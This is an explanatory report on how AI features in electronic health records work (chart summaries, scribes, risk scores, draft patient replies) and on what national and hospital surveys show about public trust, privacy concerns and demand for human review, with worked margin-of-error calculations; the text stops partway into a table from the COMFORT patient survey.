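# What clinicians and patients think of AI in electronic health records: trust, privacy, security and human supervision

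## AI in the health record and how attitudes to it are measured

An electronic health record is a clinic or hospital's digital file of a patient's history, test results, notes and prescriptions, which patients can often read in part through a website or app. Since 2023, companies that sell record software have been building generative AI into it, alongside older programs that predict risks or read medical images. The new features summarise charts, write up visits and draft answers to patients' messages. Clinicians (doctors, nurses, physician assistants and others who treat patients) see the output on the screens they already use. Patients often cannot tell whether AI played a part in their care. In June 2026, 46% of American adults were not sure whether it had, according to *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, by the polling organisation Pew Research Center.

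Pollsters, hospitals and academics have asked people what they think of AI in health records. The answers depend a good deal on what people picture when they hear "AI". AI features in the record differ enough that it helps to follow them through a single visit.

### One visit, feature by feature

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman with heart failure is due to see her cardiologist. Her hospital, like most in the studies covered here, uses health record software from Epic.

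A chart summary is an AI-written digest of a patient's record that a clinician, such as a cardiologist, can read before a visit. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's version at UC San Diego in 2024. The physician chose discharge summaries, emergency notes or clinic notes, and the tool sent them to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with one fixed instruction for every department. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (units of text somewhat shorter than a word), so long charts did not fit. Newer models can handle far more.

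Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries. The researchers counted 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of invented or wrong information, including a summary that described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the cardiology note called it severe. Ten physicians are too few to establish an error rate, but the imbalance matters for supervision because omissions can be found only by opening the notes that the summary was supposed to save physicians from reading. The physician has to verify the summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. Clinicians were already using Epic's summary more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, according to Epic.

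*Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes how cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, use an AI scribe, software that records a visit and writes a draft note for the health record. The cardiologist asks whether the patient minds the computer listening, then starts the scribe by tapping a phone, which serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the audio, and 15 to 60 seconds later a draft note appears in the record, sometimes with suggested orders for the clinician to approve. The system deletes the audio after a week.

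*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) explains to clinicians how recorded speech becomes a note in three steps. The device converts sound into numbers. Speech-recognition software converts the numbers into a transcript and labels who spoke. A language model then turns the transcript into a note in the format the clinic wants. Each step works only on the output of the previous one, so an early mistake can carry through to the note. For example, if the software attributes the doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note may record chest pain that the patient never reported. The transcript may also omit anything that nobody says aloud.

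Epic's scribe also reads the patient's chart. Meijer and de Jong give the example of a spoken "diuretic", which the model can match to the patient's prescription for furosemide. They also saw notes in which the stomach drug pantoprazole had become the Dutch word for plant care, and a cardiology patient was advised to continue chemotherapy. They concluded that it is unsafe to scan these notes quickly, as a specialist would a junior doctor's, and that the clinician must read every line before signing.

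AI scribes differ in where recordings are stored and for how long. The Abridge scribe in *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* sent encrypted audio to cloud servers in the United States and left nothing on the clinician's phone. Microsoft's scribe keeps audio and transcripts for up to 90 days, according to the company's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. UCLA Health keeps them for 14 days, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026). Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, note that no common standard governs how vendors handle this data.

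Gerke and Simon (2025) explain in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that in the United States the vendor of an AI scribe probably counts as a hospital's "business associate" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and so has to protect the data. A doctor who picks a scribe without a formal contract loses that protection, and only the vendor's own terms apply. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says clinicians must tell patients at the start of the session that a scribe is in use, accept a refusal, and check each note before it enters the record. The organisation may then delete the recording.

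If the patient were in hospital, another program might be computing a risk score, which estimates her chance of some bad event. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) gives the Epic Sepsis Model as an example. It uses data already in the record to produce a score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without an explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require a review before hospitals started using the model, because its guidance exempts this kind of decision-support software. The clinician who sees the score decides whether to act on it. Hekler and Buettner class the model as contested because it performed poorly on outside data and because of alert fatigue, in which staff stop heeding warnings that come too often. Since the score needs no new recording, there is no obvious point at which to ask the patient's permission. Epic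 has also previewed a newer risk-prediction system, Cosmos AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM*.

A diagnostic suggestion proposes what condition the patient may have. One function in Microsoft's *AI Capabilities in DAX Copilot for Epic* summarises the diagnostic evidence from the visit's symptoms, laboratory results and imaging, but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. It works from what the scribe has captured, so the vendor already has the patient's data. By contrast, Hekler and Buettner describe LumineticsCore, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and returns a yes-or-no result on its own. More than 1,000 American sites use it. Gerke and Simon argue that a scribe is unlikely to count legally as a medical device as long as it only transcribes, but it could if it began interpreting the record.

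Health record software can draft replies to messages that patients send through a clinic's website. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) studied Epic's version at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. The software sorted each message into one of four groups (general, results, medications or paperwork). It then sent the message to GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, along with instructions for that group and selected chart data such as age, allergies, medication list and future appointments. An earlier set-up in Wisconsin, described in *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, also included the latest clinical note.

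The Groningen system encrypted data sent to and from the model, and the hospital's arrangement prevented Microsoft staff from reading the messages. The clinician saw the patient's message with the draft and could start from the draft or a blank page, but could not send the draft straight to the patient. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, describes the same routine for explanations of test results. Software can make a clinician open a draft but cannot make them read it carefully, and people tend to accept a computer's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias.

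### Who decides

The features differ most in how they divide the decision between software and clinician. The four possible arrangements are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the clinician does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone | The AI's decision stands | An eye-screening result that no specialist reviews |
| AI acts and a clinician can override | The AI's decision stands | Software that renews a prescription unless a doctor cancels it (invented) |
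| A clinician decides with AI advice | Nothing happens | A risk score, a draft note awaiting signature |
| No AI | Nothing happens | A doctor working from the chart and the examination |

In both the second and third arrangements, the clinician can have the final say, meaning the authority to make the medical decision whatever the AI recommends. But in the second, she has to notice a problem and step in, perhaps after the decision has taken effect. Human supervision in the strict sense means that a clinician reviews the output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The third arrangement meets this definition, but the second does so only in some cases.

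Surveys often don't distinguish between a doctor relying on AI and AI making the decisions. In the autumn of 2026, Pew found that 60% of American adults would feel uncomfortable if their health care provider "relied on AI" for diagnosis and treatment. The news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026) gives that figure right after describing people as uncomfortable with AI "making" diagnoses or treatment decisions. But a doctor who glances at a risk score and a doctor who passes on whatever the AI produces both rely on AI to some extent, and respondents could have had either in mind. Hekler and Buettner cite the same percentage from an earlier Pew survey of 11,004 adults as evidence that patients want human oversight. Patients may well want it, but the question can't show this because it didn't ask respondents to choose between supervised and unsupervised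 AI.

Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026), a poll of 1,000 people, asked about individual tasks, and 62.9% would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. Those respondents reject AI acting alone, but it is unclear whether they would still count a doctor who consults an AI as a human provider. Gallup asked about AI making decisions about care, and Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that patients were more open to the idea than providers assumed, provided that a human oversaw it. The Gallup and Pew results can seem contradictory when respondents are only picturing different divisions of work between AI and humans.

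### Trust and privacy, and what they get confused with

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system or institution. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify relying on it, such as accuracy and accountability. Opinion surveys can measure only trust, which does not always match trustworthiness. Hospitals relied on the Epic Sepsis Model although it did poorly on outside data, and patients may refuse a tool that works. Hekler and Buettner cite a study by Benda and colleagues in which 57.8% of participants were uncomfortable with an AI system that was more than 98% accurate but could not explain itself. At 90% accuracy, the share rose to 76.6%. Trust scores are therefore weak evidence of a tool's quality or safety.

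Privacy and security also differ. Privacy is control over who may see health data and for what purpose, whereas security is protection of the data against theft, loss or tampering. Gerke and Simon describe an American chiropractor whose patients had agreed to recordings for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to accept long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. The patients lost their privacy even though there was no security breach.

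AI scribes raise the same problem in a legal form. HIPAA does not cover data from which a hospital has removed names and other identifiers, so the hospital may pass such data on. Gerke and Simon warn that others can often identify the patients by matching the data with other datasets. Microsoft encrypts what its scribe collects, and it also uses de-identified or pseudonymised data (with codes in place of names) to improve its models. *Beyond human ears*, a paper on the risks of scribes, treats this reuse as separate from secure storage because a patient who agrees to a recording for her own care may not expect it to train software, and warns that reuse could damage patients' trust. Encryption does not address this concern. Official material does not always distinguish secure storage from reuse. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of guidance on scribes, contrasts an English hospital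 leaflet that promises patients a "fully secure environment" with the detailed privacy assessments that health authorities demand of hospitals.

A respondent who ticks "concerned about my data" may be worried about hackers, the vendor, or neither. Gerke and Simon build their discussion around a fictional patient who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. When the doctor presses, the patient agrees to the recording but then asks nothing. This patient is troubled that the recording exists at all.

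### How a survey reaches its respondents

How well a survey represents a population depends first on how its respondents were recruited. Pew uses a probability panel, a pool of people recruited at random. According to *Methodology* (Pasquini, 2026), Pew draws a random sample of home addresses from the US Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It then posts a letter with a small incentive to each address, inviting the adult with the next birthday to join. Those who join answer surveys repeatedly, mostly online. A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach or who volunteered, such as patients who respond to a notice in a waiting room. It can show what kinds of opinion exist and support comparisons within the sample, but its percentages describe only the people who answered.

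Even a good survey can have a low overall response rate. Pew invited 4,069 panel members to its June 2026 survey and 3,488 answered, a rate of 86%. But the cumulative rate, which also accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%. A low rate does not bias the results if the people who answer resemble those who do not. Pollsters try to make the sample resemble the population by weighting, which means counting members of under-represented groups for more and members of over-represented groups for less. Weighting can correct for traits the pollster knows, such as age or education, but it cannot fully correct for a trait like willingness to answer letters from strangers, which could plausibly affect answers about trust in institutions.

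### What the wording does

Small changes in a question's wording can change what it measures. Pew used to ask whether people had ever used an AI chatbot and now asks whether they ever use one. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up would answer yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so Pew Research Center (2026) lists the two as separate series. Pollsters can test the effect of wording directly. According to its questionnaire, Pew's February survey assigned panel members at random to one of two forms (Pew Research Center, 2026). If a pollster words a question differently on each form, a gap between the two groups' answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

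Survey questions that list options tend to raise the count for everything listed and to miss whatever the pollster left off. In its June survey, Pew named six uses of AI and asked whether a provider should tell the patient about each. For scheduling an appointment, 56% said yes. Probably few would have thought of scheduling if Pew had asked an open question about what people would want to be told. Open questions show what is already on people's minds, but they undercount worries that respondents do not think to mention.

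Survey results also depend on whether respondents can answer "not sure". When Pew asked whether providers had ever used AI in the respondent's care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Excluding the unsure group would raise the yes share to 30% (16 of 53) without anyone changing their answer. If the survey had not offered the option, many of those people would have had to guess. On whether patients should be told about AI, only 9% or 10% were unsure, depending on the task, so the handling of unsure answers matters much less there. Reports also do not always separate uncertainty from nonresponse. For its February survey, Pew combined "don't know" answers given by telephone with refusals and questions left blank online.

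### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance. The margin of error puts a size on that difference:

margin = z × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, n is the number of respondents, and z is 1.96 for the usual 95% confidence level. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure.

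The margin of error for a share p of n respondents is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n). If 50% of 1,000 respondents say yes, the margin is 3.1 percentage points, so the true share plausibly lies between about 47% and 53%. The margin is widest at 50%; for a result of 16% it would be 2.3 points. In a subgroup of 250 people, the margin at 50% doubles to 6.2 points, so differences between small groups of patients are often hard to distinguish from chance.

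Weighting widens the margin, because a few heavily weighted people can then sway the result. The usual correction multiplies the margin by the square root of the design effect, which is

design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) / (sum of the weights)²

Suppose half of the 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half have a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,250, so the design effect is 1.25. Its square root is 1.12, so the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.5 points. The survey is about as precise as an unweighted one of 800 people.

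The table compares published margins of error with those the formula gives. Ohio State University's medical center ran the 1,007-person poll in January 2026, and HealthDay reported it in *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care*. Pew Research Center (2026) published the results of the largest survey, which was conducted in February. The last column gives the design effect that would account for the difference between the published and calculated margins.

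| Poll | Respondents | Formula alone | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±3.3 | 1.1 |
| Ohio State, January 2026 (HealthDay) | 1,007 | ±3.1 | ±3.5 | 1.3 |
| Pew, June 2026 (Pasquini) | 3,488 | ±1.7 | ±1.8 | 1.2 |
| Pew, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 5,119 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 | 1.4 |

The margin of error for a change between two polls is wider than the margin for either poll. The share of Americans who told Pew that they use AI chatbots went from 49% in February 2026 to 51% in June. If the samples are treated as independent, the margin for the change is the square root of 1.6² + 1.8², or 2.4 points, so the rise could be due to chance. These margins don't account for badly worded questions or people who didn't respond, and they aren't valid for a convenience sample, because its respondents aren't chosen at random.

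## National polls of the public

Pew surveyed 3,488 American adults about AI in medicine from 22 to 28 June 2026. SSRS, a polling firm, interviewed 3,362 of them online and 126 by telephone, in English or Spanish. Pew oversampled Asian adults so that it could report on them separately, then weighted their answers down to match their share of the population. The results published in August cover whether patients want to be told about the use of AI and whether they feel any control over it. Those published in October cover which tasks people would hand to AI and how they expect it to affect their care.

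### Which tasks people would hand over

Pew asked people whether they were open to AI doing each of eight tasks on its own, open to it with human review, or against AI having any part. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the widest support for translating for patients. For that task, 52% were open to AI with a human doing the final review, 26% were open to it with no review, and 12% wanted no AI. A solid majority were also open to AI scheduling, and about half or more would accept AI analysing scans and lab tests or explaining the results, with a person reviewing.

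Support was lower for diagnosis and for decisions on insurance claims. On claims, 46% wanted no AI involvement. About four in ten white, Black and Hispanic adults would accept AI in some role, but only 5% of respondents would let it decide alone, so the great majority of those who would allow it want a person to check the result.

Pew's headline is that Americans want humans "making final calls", which goes a little further than their answers. Respondents chose human review. Checking a translation or scan reading, with the power to reject it, is different from a doctor making the decision and consulting AI along the way. Someone who picked "with human review" for diagnosis could have meant either. Pew also did not tell respondents that review takes up clinicians' time or that reviewers miss errors, and people with no strong view may well have found the middle answer the natural choice.

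Verasight's May 2026 poll asked for which tasks people would trust only a human provider "versus an AI agent", without offering AI with human review as an answer. For interpreting lab results, medication or health record information, 50.9% would trust only a human. The figure was 57.5% for concerns about medicines and 53.3% for judging whether a medicine is necessary, but only 31.8% for dietary advice. Some of the people who chose only a human for lab results would probably have accepted AI with human review, so the order of the tasks is more informative than any one percentage. The two polls agree fairly well on that order, with people more likely to want a human for decisions that could harm them.

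Insurance claims may be a special case. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* reports that at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurance companies, AI companies or the government would handle AI in health care. Respondents had more confidence in doctors, with 26% reporting high confidence, 34% some, and 25% little or none. People who expect insurers to use AI to refuse claims will want it kept out of claims however accurate it is. Pew's question doesn't distinguish distrust of the software from distrust of the company running it.

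### Comfort and expected effects

Sixty percent of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with their own doctor using AI for things like diagnosis and treatment, 30% said they would be comfortable, and 10% were not sure. The question did not mention supervision, so someone open to AI reading scans under human supervision could still have answered "uncomfortable".

People were almost evenly split on how AI would affect patients' health, with 37% expecting better outcomes, 36% worse, and 26% not much difference. They were much more pessimistic about the relationship between patients and doctors, which 47% expected to get worse and 10% better. About half also expected the privacy of health information to get worse. Access to care was the only area where optimists clearly outnumbered pessimists, by 31% to 20%. For costs, 26% expected AI to make them worse and 19% better.

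The public's attitude to medical AI varies by question. A sizeable group seems to think that AI could help patients get well or get an appointment, but that it will damage their dealings with the doctor. Depending on the effect, between 22% and 32% of respondents answered "not sure", which is enough to reverse some of the narrower gaps, such as the 7-point lead for pessimists on costs.

### Being told, and having a say

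In a Pew survey, 72% of respondents said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell patients about using AI in their care, including 44% who called it extremely important. Pew reversed the order of the answers for some respondents, so the result does not depend on which end of the scale came first.

In a separate question, Pew Research Center (2026) asked half its sample (1,737 people) about disclosure for each of six tasks. The margin of error for this half is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the full sample. The table gives the share who said a provider or their office should tell them.

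| Task done by AI | All adults | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a diagnosis | 81% | 86% | 72% | 64% | 83% |
| Analyse medical scans | 81% | 85% | 78% | 65% | 84% |
| Explain lab results | 80% | 84% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% | 75% | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% | 65% | 64% | 58% | 63% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% | 57% | 60% | 46% | 53% |

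The figures for Asian adults represent English speakers only. Demand for disclosure was higher for tasks closer to a medical decision, though it varied less by task than openness to AI did. Nearly two-thirds wanted to know if AI was used even for refills, which few people would call a medical judgement. For note-taking the figure was 72%, lower than for diagnosis but still a large majority for a task that a clinic might regard as clerical. This result is most relevant to AI scribes, which are already common.

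White adults were 22 points more likely than Black adults to say that a provider should tell them about AI in a diagnosis. Pew's half sample probably included only about 200 Black adults, if it matched their share of the population, which would put the margin of error on their figure at roughly 7 points. The gap is too wide to be due to chance. Among Black adults, 18% said that a provider need not tell them and 15% were not sure, compared with 7% for each answer among white adults. Part of the gap therefore reflects uncertainty, and Pew did not ask people the reasons for their answers.

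In a Pew poll, 53% of people said they had "not too much" or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care, 16% said they had "some", and 17% said "quite a bit" or "a great deal". Among White adults, 60% felt they had little or no say, compared with 43% of Black, 42% of Asian and 40% of Hispanic adults. When asked to choose between two statements, 63% of people said they wanted more say and 21% said they were comfortable with the amount they had.

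Pew's question mentioned no drawback to having more say, so it is unsurprising that most people wanted it. The 63% is best read as a sign that few people are content with the say they have. It does not show what a hospital should do, because more say could mean a notice on the wall, a box to tick, or a right to refuse. Pew's disclosure questions asked about telling patients, not about getting their agreement, so the 81% for diagnosis does not measure how many people want to give consent.

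In Pew's survey, 46% of adults could not say whether any provider had ever used AI in their care. It is therefore odd that 17% feel they have a good deal of say, since it is hard to control something one cannot detect. Even among the 607 respondents who were sure a provider had used AI, only 22% understood how it was used extremely or very well, while 44% understood somewhat and 32% not too well or not at all. Of adults with a postgraduate degree, 25% said a provider had used it, against 11% of those with a high school diploma or less, perhaps because education helps people notice AI or makes them readier to assume it is there. The share who were unsure was similar in the two groups, at 48% and 46%.

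### December 2022 and June 2026 compared

Pew Research Center (2023) had earlier asked some of the same questions of 11,004 members of the same panel, from 12 to 18 December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The margin of error was 1.4 points, according to The Hill's *Majority in new poll would be uncomfortable with health care provider*. IT-Online reported the answers in detail.

| Question and answer | December 2022 | June 2026 |
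|---|---|---|
| Own provider using AI: uncomfortable | 60% | 60% |
| Own provider using AI: comfortable | 39% | 30% |
| Own provider using AI: not sure | – | 10% |
| Patients' health: better | 38% | 37% |
| Patients' health: worse | 33% | 36% |
| Patients' health: not much difference | 27% | 26% |
| Patient-provider relationship: worse | 57% | 47% |
| Patient-provider relationship: better | 13% | 10% |

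The second row shows comfort falling by 9 points in three and a half years, but some of that drop may come from a change in the answers people could choose. The two answers in 2022 add up to 99%, which leaves only about 1% for people who skipped the question, so few if any could have answered "not sure". In 2026 that answer was available, and 10% chose it.

If Pew had not offered the new "unsure" option in 2026, between 30% and 40% of people would have said they were comfortable, depending on how the unsure leaned. The 2022 figure of 39% is within that range, but opinion would have stayed the same only if nine in ten of the unsure would otherwise have said "comfortable". If they had split the same way as everyone else, discomfort would have risen from about 61% in 2022 to 67%. A modest rise in discomfort is therefore more likely than no change, but the survey cannot establish it, and the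 9-point fall in comfort is not a trend.

The wording of the question may also have changed. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) gives the 2022 wording, which asked about AI used "to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments", and IT-Online describes a provider who "relied on" it. Pew's chart of the 2026 answers refers to a doctor who "used AI". "Relied on" suggests more dependence than "used", so if respondents saw "used" in 2026, they might have been expected to object less, but they did not object less.

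The share of respondents expecting the relationship between patients and doctors to get worse fell from 57% in 2022 to 47% in 2026, but this apparent improvement should also be read with caution. The share expecting the relationship to improve fell as well, and more than a fifth of respondents in 2026 were unsure. Among people who expected a change, the proportion expecting a change for the worse was almost the same in both years, at 81% in 2022 and 82% in 2026.

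The question on patients' health gives the clearest comparison between the two surveys, because its three answers account for nearly everyone in both years. The share expecting worse outcomes rose by 3 points. The margin of error for a change between the surveys is about 2.3 points, so the rise may be real, though rounding could account for a third of it. Yam and colleagues call opinion largely unchanged, which is fair for the country as a whole.

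The overall result stayed flat, but age groups moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to make patients' health worse rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health rose by 8 points to 42%. Pessimism also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and by 12 points among Black adults. Changes this large are hard to attribute to chance, even in subgroups. If Pew had reached only 300 people under 30 in June, the margin of error on the 45% would still have been about 6 points.

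Comfort with AI shows the same reversal by age, and here "not sure" answers can't explain it. IT-Online lists younger adults in 2022 among the groups more open to AI in their own care, but by 2026 they were the least open. Pasquini (2026), in *Appendix*, reports that 23% of adults under 30 were comfortable, 68% were uncomfortable and 9% were unsure, while 34% of those 65 and over were comfortable and 57% were not. Even if every unsure young adult had said "comfortable", the under-30 total would have reached only 32%, still below that of the older group. Pew has separately reported that young adults are increasingly wary of AI because they worry about jobs, so their change of mind about AI in medicine may have begun with concerns outside it.

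In 2022, Pew also asked about particular uses of AI. It found that 65% would want AI used to screen their own skin for cancer, and 55% thought it would make the diagnosis more accurate. However, 59% would not want AI-driven surgical robots, and 79% would not want a chatbot for mental health support. Many of the 60% who were uncomfortable with AI in diagnosis must also have wanted it for skin cancer screening, probably because they pictured a better camera rather than a machine in place of a doctor.

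In 2022, more respondents thought AI would reduce providers' mistakes (40%) than increase them (27%). Among those who saw racial or ethnic bias in health care as a problem, 51% expected AI to reduce it and 15% to make it worse. Black adults were also more likely to expect improvement, but by a narrower margin (40% to 25%). Three-quarters of respondents were more concerned that providers would adopt AI too quickly, before understanding the risks, while 23% were more concerned that they would adopt it too slowly.

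### Ohio State's ten-point fall

Ohio State University's medical center has run a national poll twice. The share of adults open to AI being part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026 (SSRS, 2026). The share who believed that AI can make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. SSRS put the questions on its omnibus, a twice-monthly survey that has a randomly recruited sample and sells space to several clients.

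The 10-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 poll had a published margin of error of 3.5 points, and it is reasonable to assume the same for 2024 because the samples were almost the same size (1,006 people in 2024 and 1,007 in 2026). The margin for the change is then √(3.5² + 3.5²), or 4.9 points, so the true drop was plausibly anywhere from 5 to 15 points. Chance would be a reasonable explanation only if the weighting were extremely uneven, with a design effect above 5. The 9-point fall in perceived efficiency also exceeds the 4.9-point margin.

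Sampling error is not the only reason the two polls might differ. People may have understood "AI" differently in January 2026 than in 2024, when fewer of them had used a chatbot or encountered an AI scribe. Two polls are also too few to distinguish a steady decline from a temporary dip. And openness to AI "as part of" one's care is vague. *Americans Have Mixed Feelings About AI in Health Care, Poll Finds* (Thompson, 2024) reports that in the 2024 poll 70% were comfortable with AI taking notes during an appointment and 75% thought it could help minimise human errors, while 56% found AI in health care a little scary. At least 18% of the sample were therefore comfortable with an AI scribe but not open to AI in their care, perhaps because they did not count note-taking as care.

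A commercial poll had a similar result. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) puts trust in AI in health care at 44%, down from 52% in 2024, based on a study of 1,043 Americans by two market research firms. The poll adds little evidence because the report describes its headline figure sometimes as trust in AI "in healthcare" and sometimes as trust in it "for medical advice", which are different things, and because the usual margin of error would apply only if the firms had recruited at random.

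The decline in Ohio State's polling does not contradict Pew's unchanged result on patients' health. Pew's two surveys were three and a half years apart, so opinion could have warmed and then cooled between them. People might also hold the same view of what AI will do for patients in general but be less willing to have it used in their own care. The comfort question gives some support to the second explanation, since discomfort probably rose a little.

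### Education, income and experience

*Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a third survey, which a Stanford-led team analysed for ARISE, a research network on clinical AI. Only about a quarter of American adults were comfortable with AI when asked about "healthcare providers using it", with no task named. Nearly a third were neutral, which leaves somewhat over 40% uncomfortable, well below Pew's 60%. The most likely reason for the difference is that ARISE offered a neutral answer, while Pew's respondents could say only that they were comfortable, uncomfortable or did not know. The comfortable share was similar in the two surveys, at about 25% for ARISE and 30% for Pew, so the choice of answers probably affects mainly how many people say they are uncomfortable.

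Many respondents also chose the midpoint on other questions in the ARISE survey. In all, 44% were neutral about doctors using AI to generate a second opinion, and 40.3% placed themselves halfway on a scale comparing their trust in AI with their trust in clinicians as sources of health information. Handler and colleagues take this to mean that experience could still persuade the public. Some respondents may have been indifferent or hurrying through a long questionnaire. Few were neutral about whether a provider or a chatbot would better help them understand their care plan, and 88.4% chose the provider.

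The researchers found no statistically significant differences by political affiliation, insurance status or overall health after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, since a few groups will differ by chance when many are compared. Opinions did differ by education, with 46.3% of college graduates favouring doctors' use of AI for second opinions, compared with 14.6% of people without a high school diploma.

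Pew found a similar but smaller difference by education. In June 2026, 41% of people with postgraduate degrees were comfortable with their doctor using AI, compared with 34% of those with only a college degree and 30% of all adults. The gap by income was wider, with 43% of upper-income adults comfortable and 22% of lower-income adults. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Among upper-income adults, 55% expected AI to lead to better health and 26% expected worse, while 25% of lower-income adults expected better and 41% expected worse. Lower-income patients may have good reason to suspect that they would get the AI while others got the doctor, but none of these polls asked about that.

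Comfort varied less by sex and race than by income. Men were more likely to be comfortable than women (36% and 24%), by about the same margin as in 2022 (46% and 33%). White and Black adults were almost equally likely to be comfortable (31% and 30%), while Hispanic adults were less likely (24%) and English-speaking Asian adults more likely (39%). Asian adults were also much more open to AI in insurance decisions (65%) than any other group.

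ARISE respondents' views of AI differed at least as much by experience with it as by education. About a third had used AI for their own health care. Of these users, 36.6% trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret lab or imaging results, compared with 10.4% of non-users. Similarly, 55.5% of users found chatbots very or extremely useful, compared with 17.9% of non-users. The survey took place at a single time, so people who already like AI may just be more likely to use it, as Handler and colleagues note. College graduates were also about twice as likely as high school graduates to have used it (46.5% against 22.9%), so education may explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

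The share of people counted as having used AI for their health depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 1,306 people, 37% of the unweighted sample, used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as working out the cause of symptoms. In Verasight's poll, about 44% had used AI tools for their health in the past three months. Angus Reid Forum USA put the share at 14%, and 88% of that group trusted AI in health care. Users are more enthusiastic when the definition of a user is narrower, as one would expect if enthusiasm leads to use. These people chose to open a chatbot, which is quite different from finding out that a doctor's software has summarised their chart.

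*Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, a public survey that asked about consent, found less general discomfort, at 42.39%. Comfort rose to 64.69% when the question specified that AI would use people's health data with their consent, but 52.61% were uncomfortable with the use of de-identified data without consent. Men, people with higher incomes and people better at using digital health tools were more likely to be comfortable, which matches the American polls on sex and income. Adults aged 65 and over were also more comfortable with AI in health care, as in Pew's 2026 survey but not its 2022 one.

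The Pew, Ohio State and ARISE polls surveyed adults in the United States, and some of their results would not apply well in other countries. The least popular use of AI in Pew's poll, deciding insurance claims, would mean little to most patients of a tax-funded service such as Britain's NHS. How people rank the clinical tasks might apply abroad better than the percentages do, because a wrong diagnosis is frightening under any payment system.

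## Surveys of patients in hospitals and clinics

National polls mostly reach people who are not ill, so questions about AI in diagnosis are hypothetical for them, whereas a patient waiting for a scan may have AI read it that day. Patients have more to lose from a mistake than the general public and more to gain from a faster or better diagnosis, so illness could make them either more or less supportive of AI. They also know the hospital and its staff, and that experience could affect their answers in either direction. For example, a patient whose cancer a doctor once missed may welcome a second reader or may no longer trust the hospital.

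Recruitment also affects the results. Waiting-room surveys miss people who avoid hospitals out of distrust, and they usually miss the sickest patients. Some patients may also rate a hospital's technology more favorably, out of politeness, when they hand the form back to its staff. Most of these surveys use convenience samples, so their totals may not represent patients in general.

### The COMFORT survey

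COMFORT, the largest survey of hospital patients' views on AI, collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between 1 February and 1 November 2023 (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*). The survey was available in 26 languages. Local staff handed it out or displayed it in waiting rooms, and patients returned it to staff or left it in a drop box. Half of the patients were in radiology departments, which see people with many different conditions, but patients who come for scans tend to be stable and may be more used to machines having a part in diagnosis.

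Overall, 57.6% of patients had a positive view of AI in medicine, about 10% had a negative view, and the rest were neutral. A larger share, 71.4%, would rather go to a hospital or practice that uses AI. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may take AI as a sign that the rest of the hospital is modern. A simpler explanation is that the second question had no neutral answer, so neutral patients had to choose. This would also explain why the share who would rather avoid AI (28.6%) was larger than the share with a negative view.

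Trust was lower than general approval. While 43.6% of patients had "much" or "very much" trust in AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis, another 37.7% chose "medium", so fewer than one in five had little trust. Patients were most favourable to AI as a second opinion for doctors (67.9%), followed by AI that analyses X-rays (59.3%) and AI that diagnoses cancer (54.6%).

The question about who should decide was more precise than Pew's. Busch and colleagues told patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, then offered five arrangements for making a diagnosis:

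| Arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
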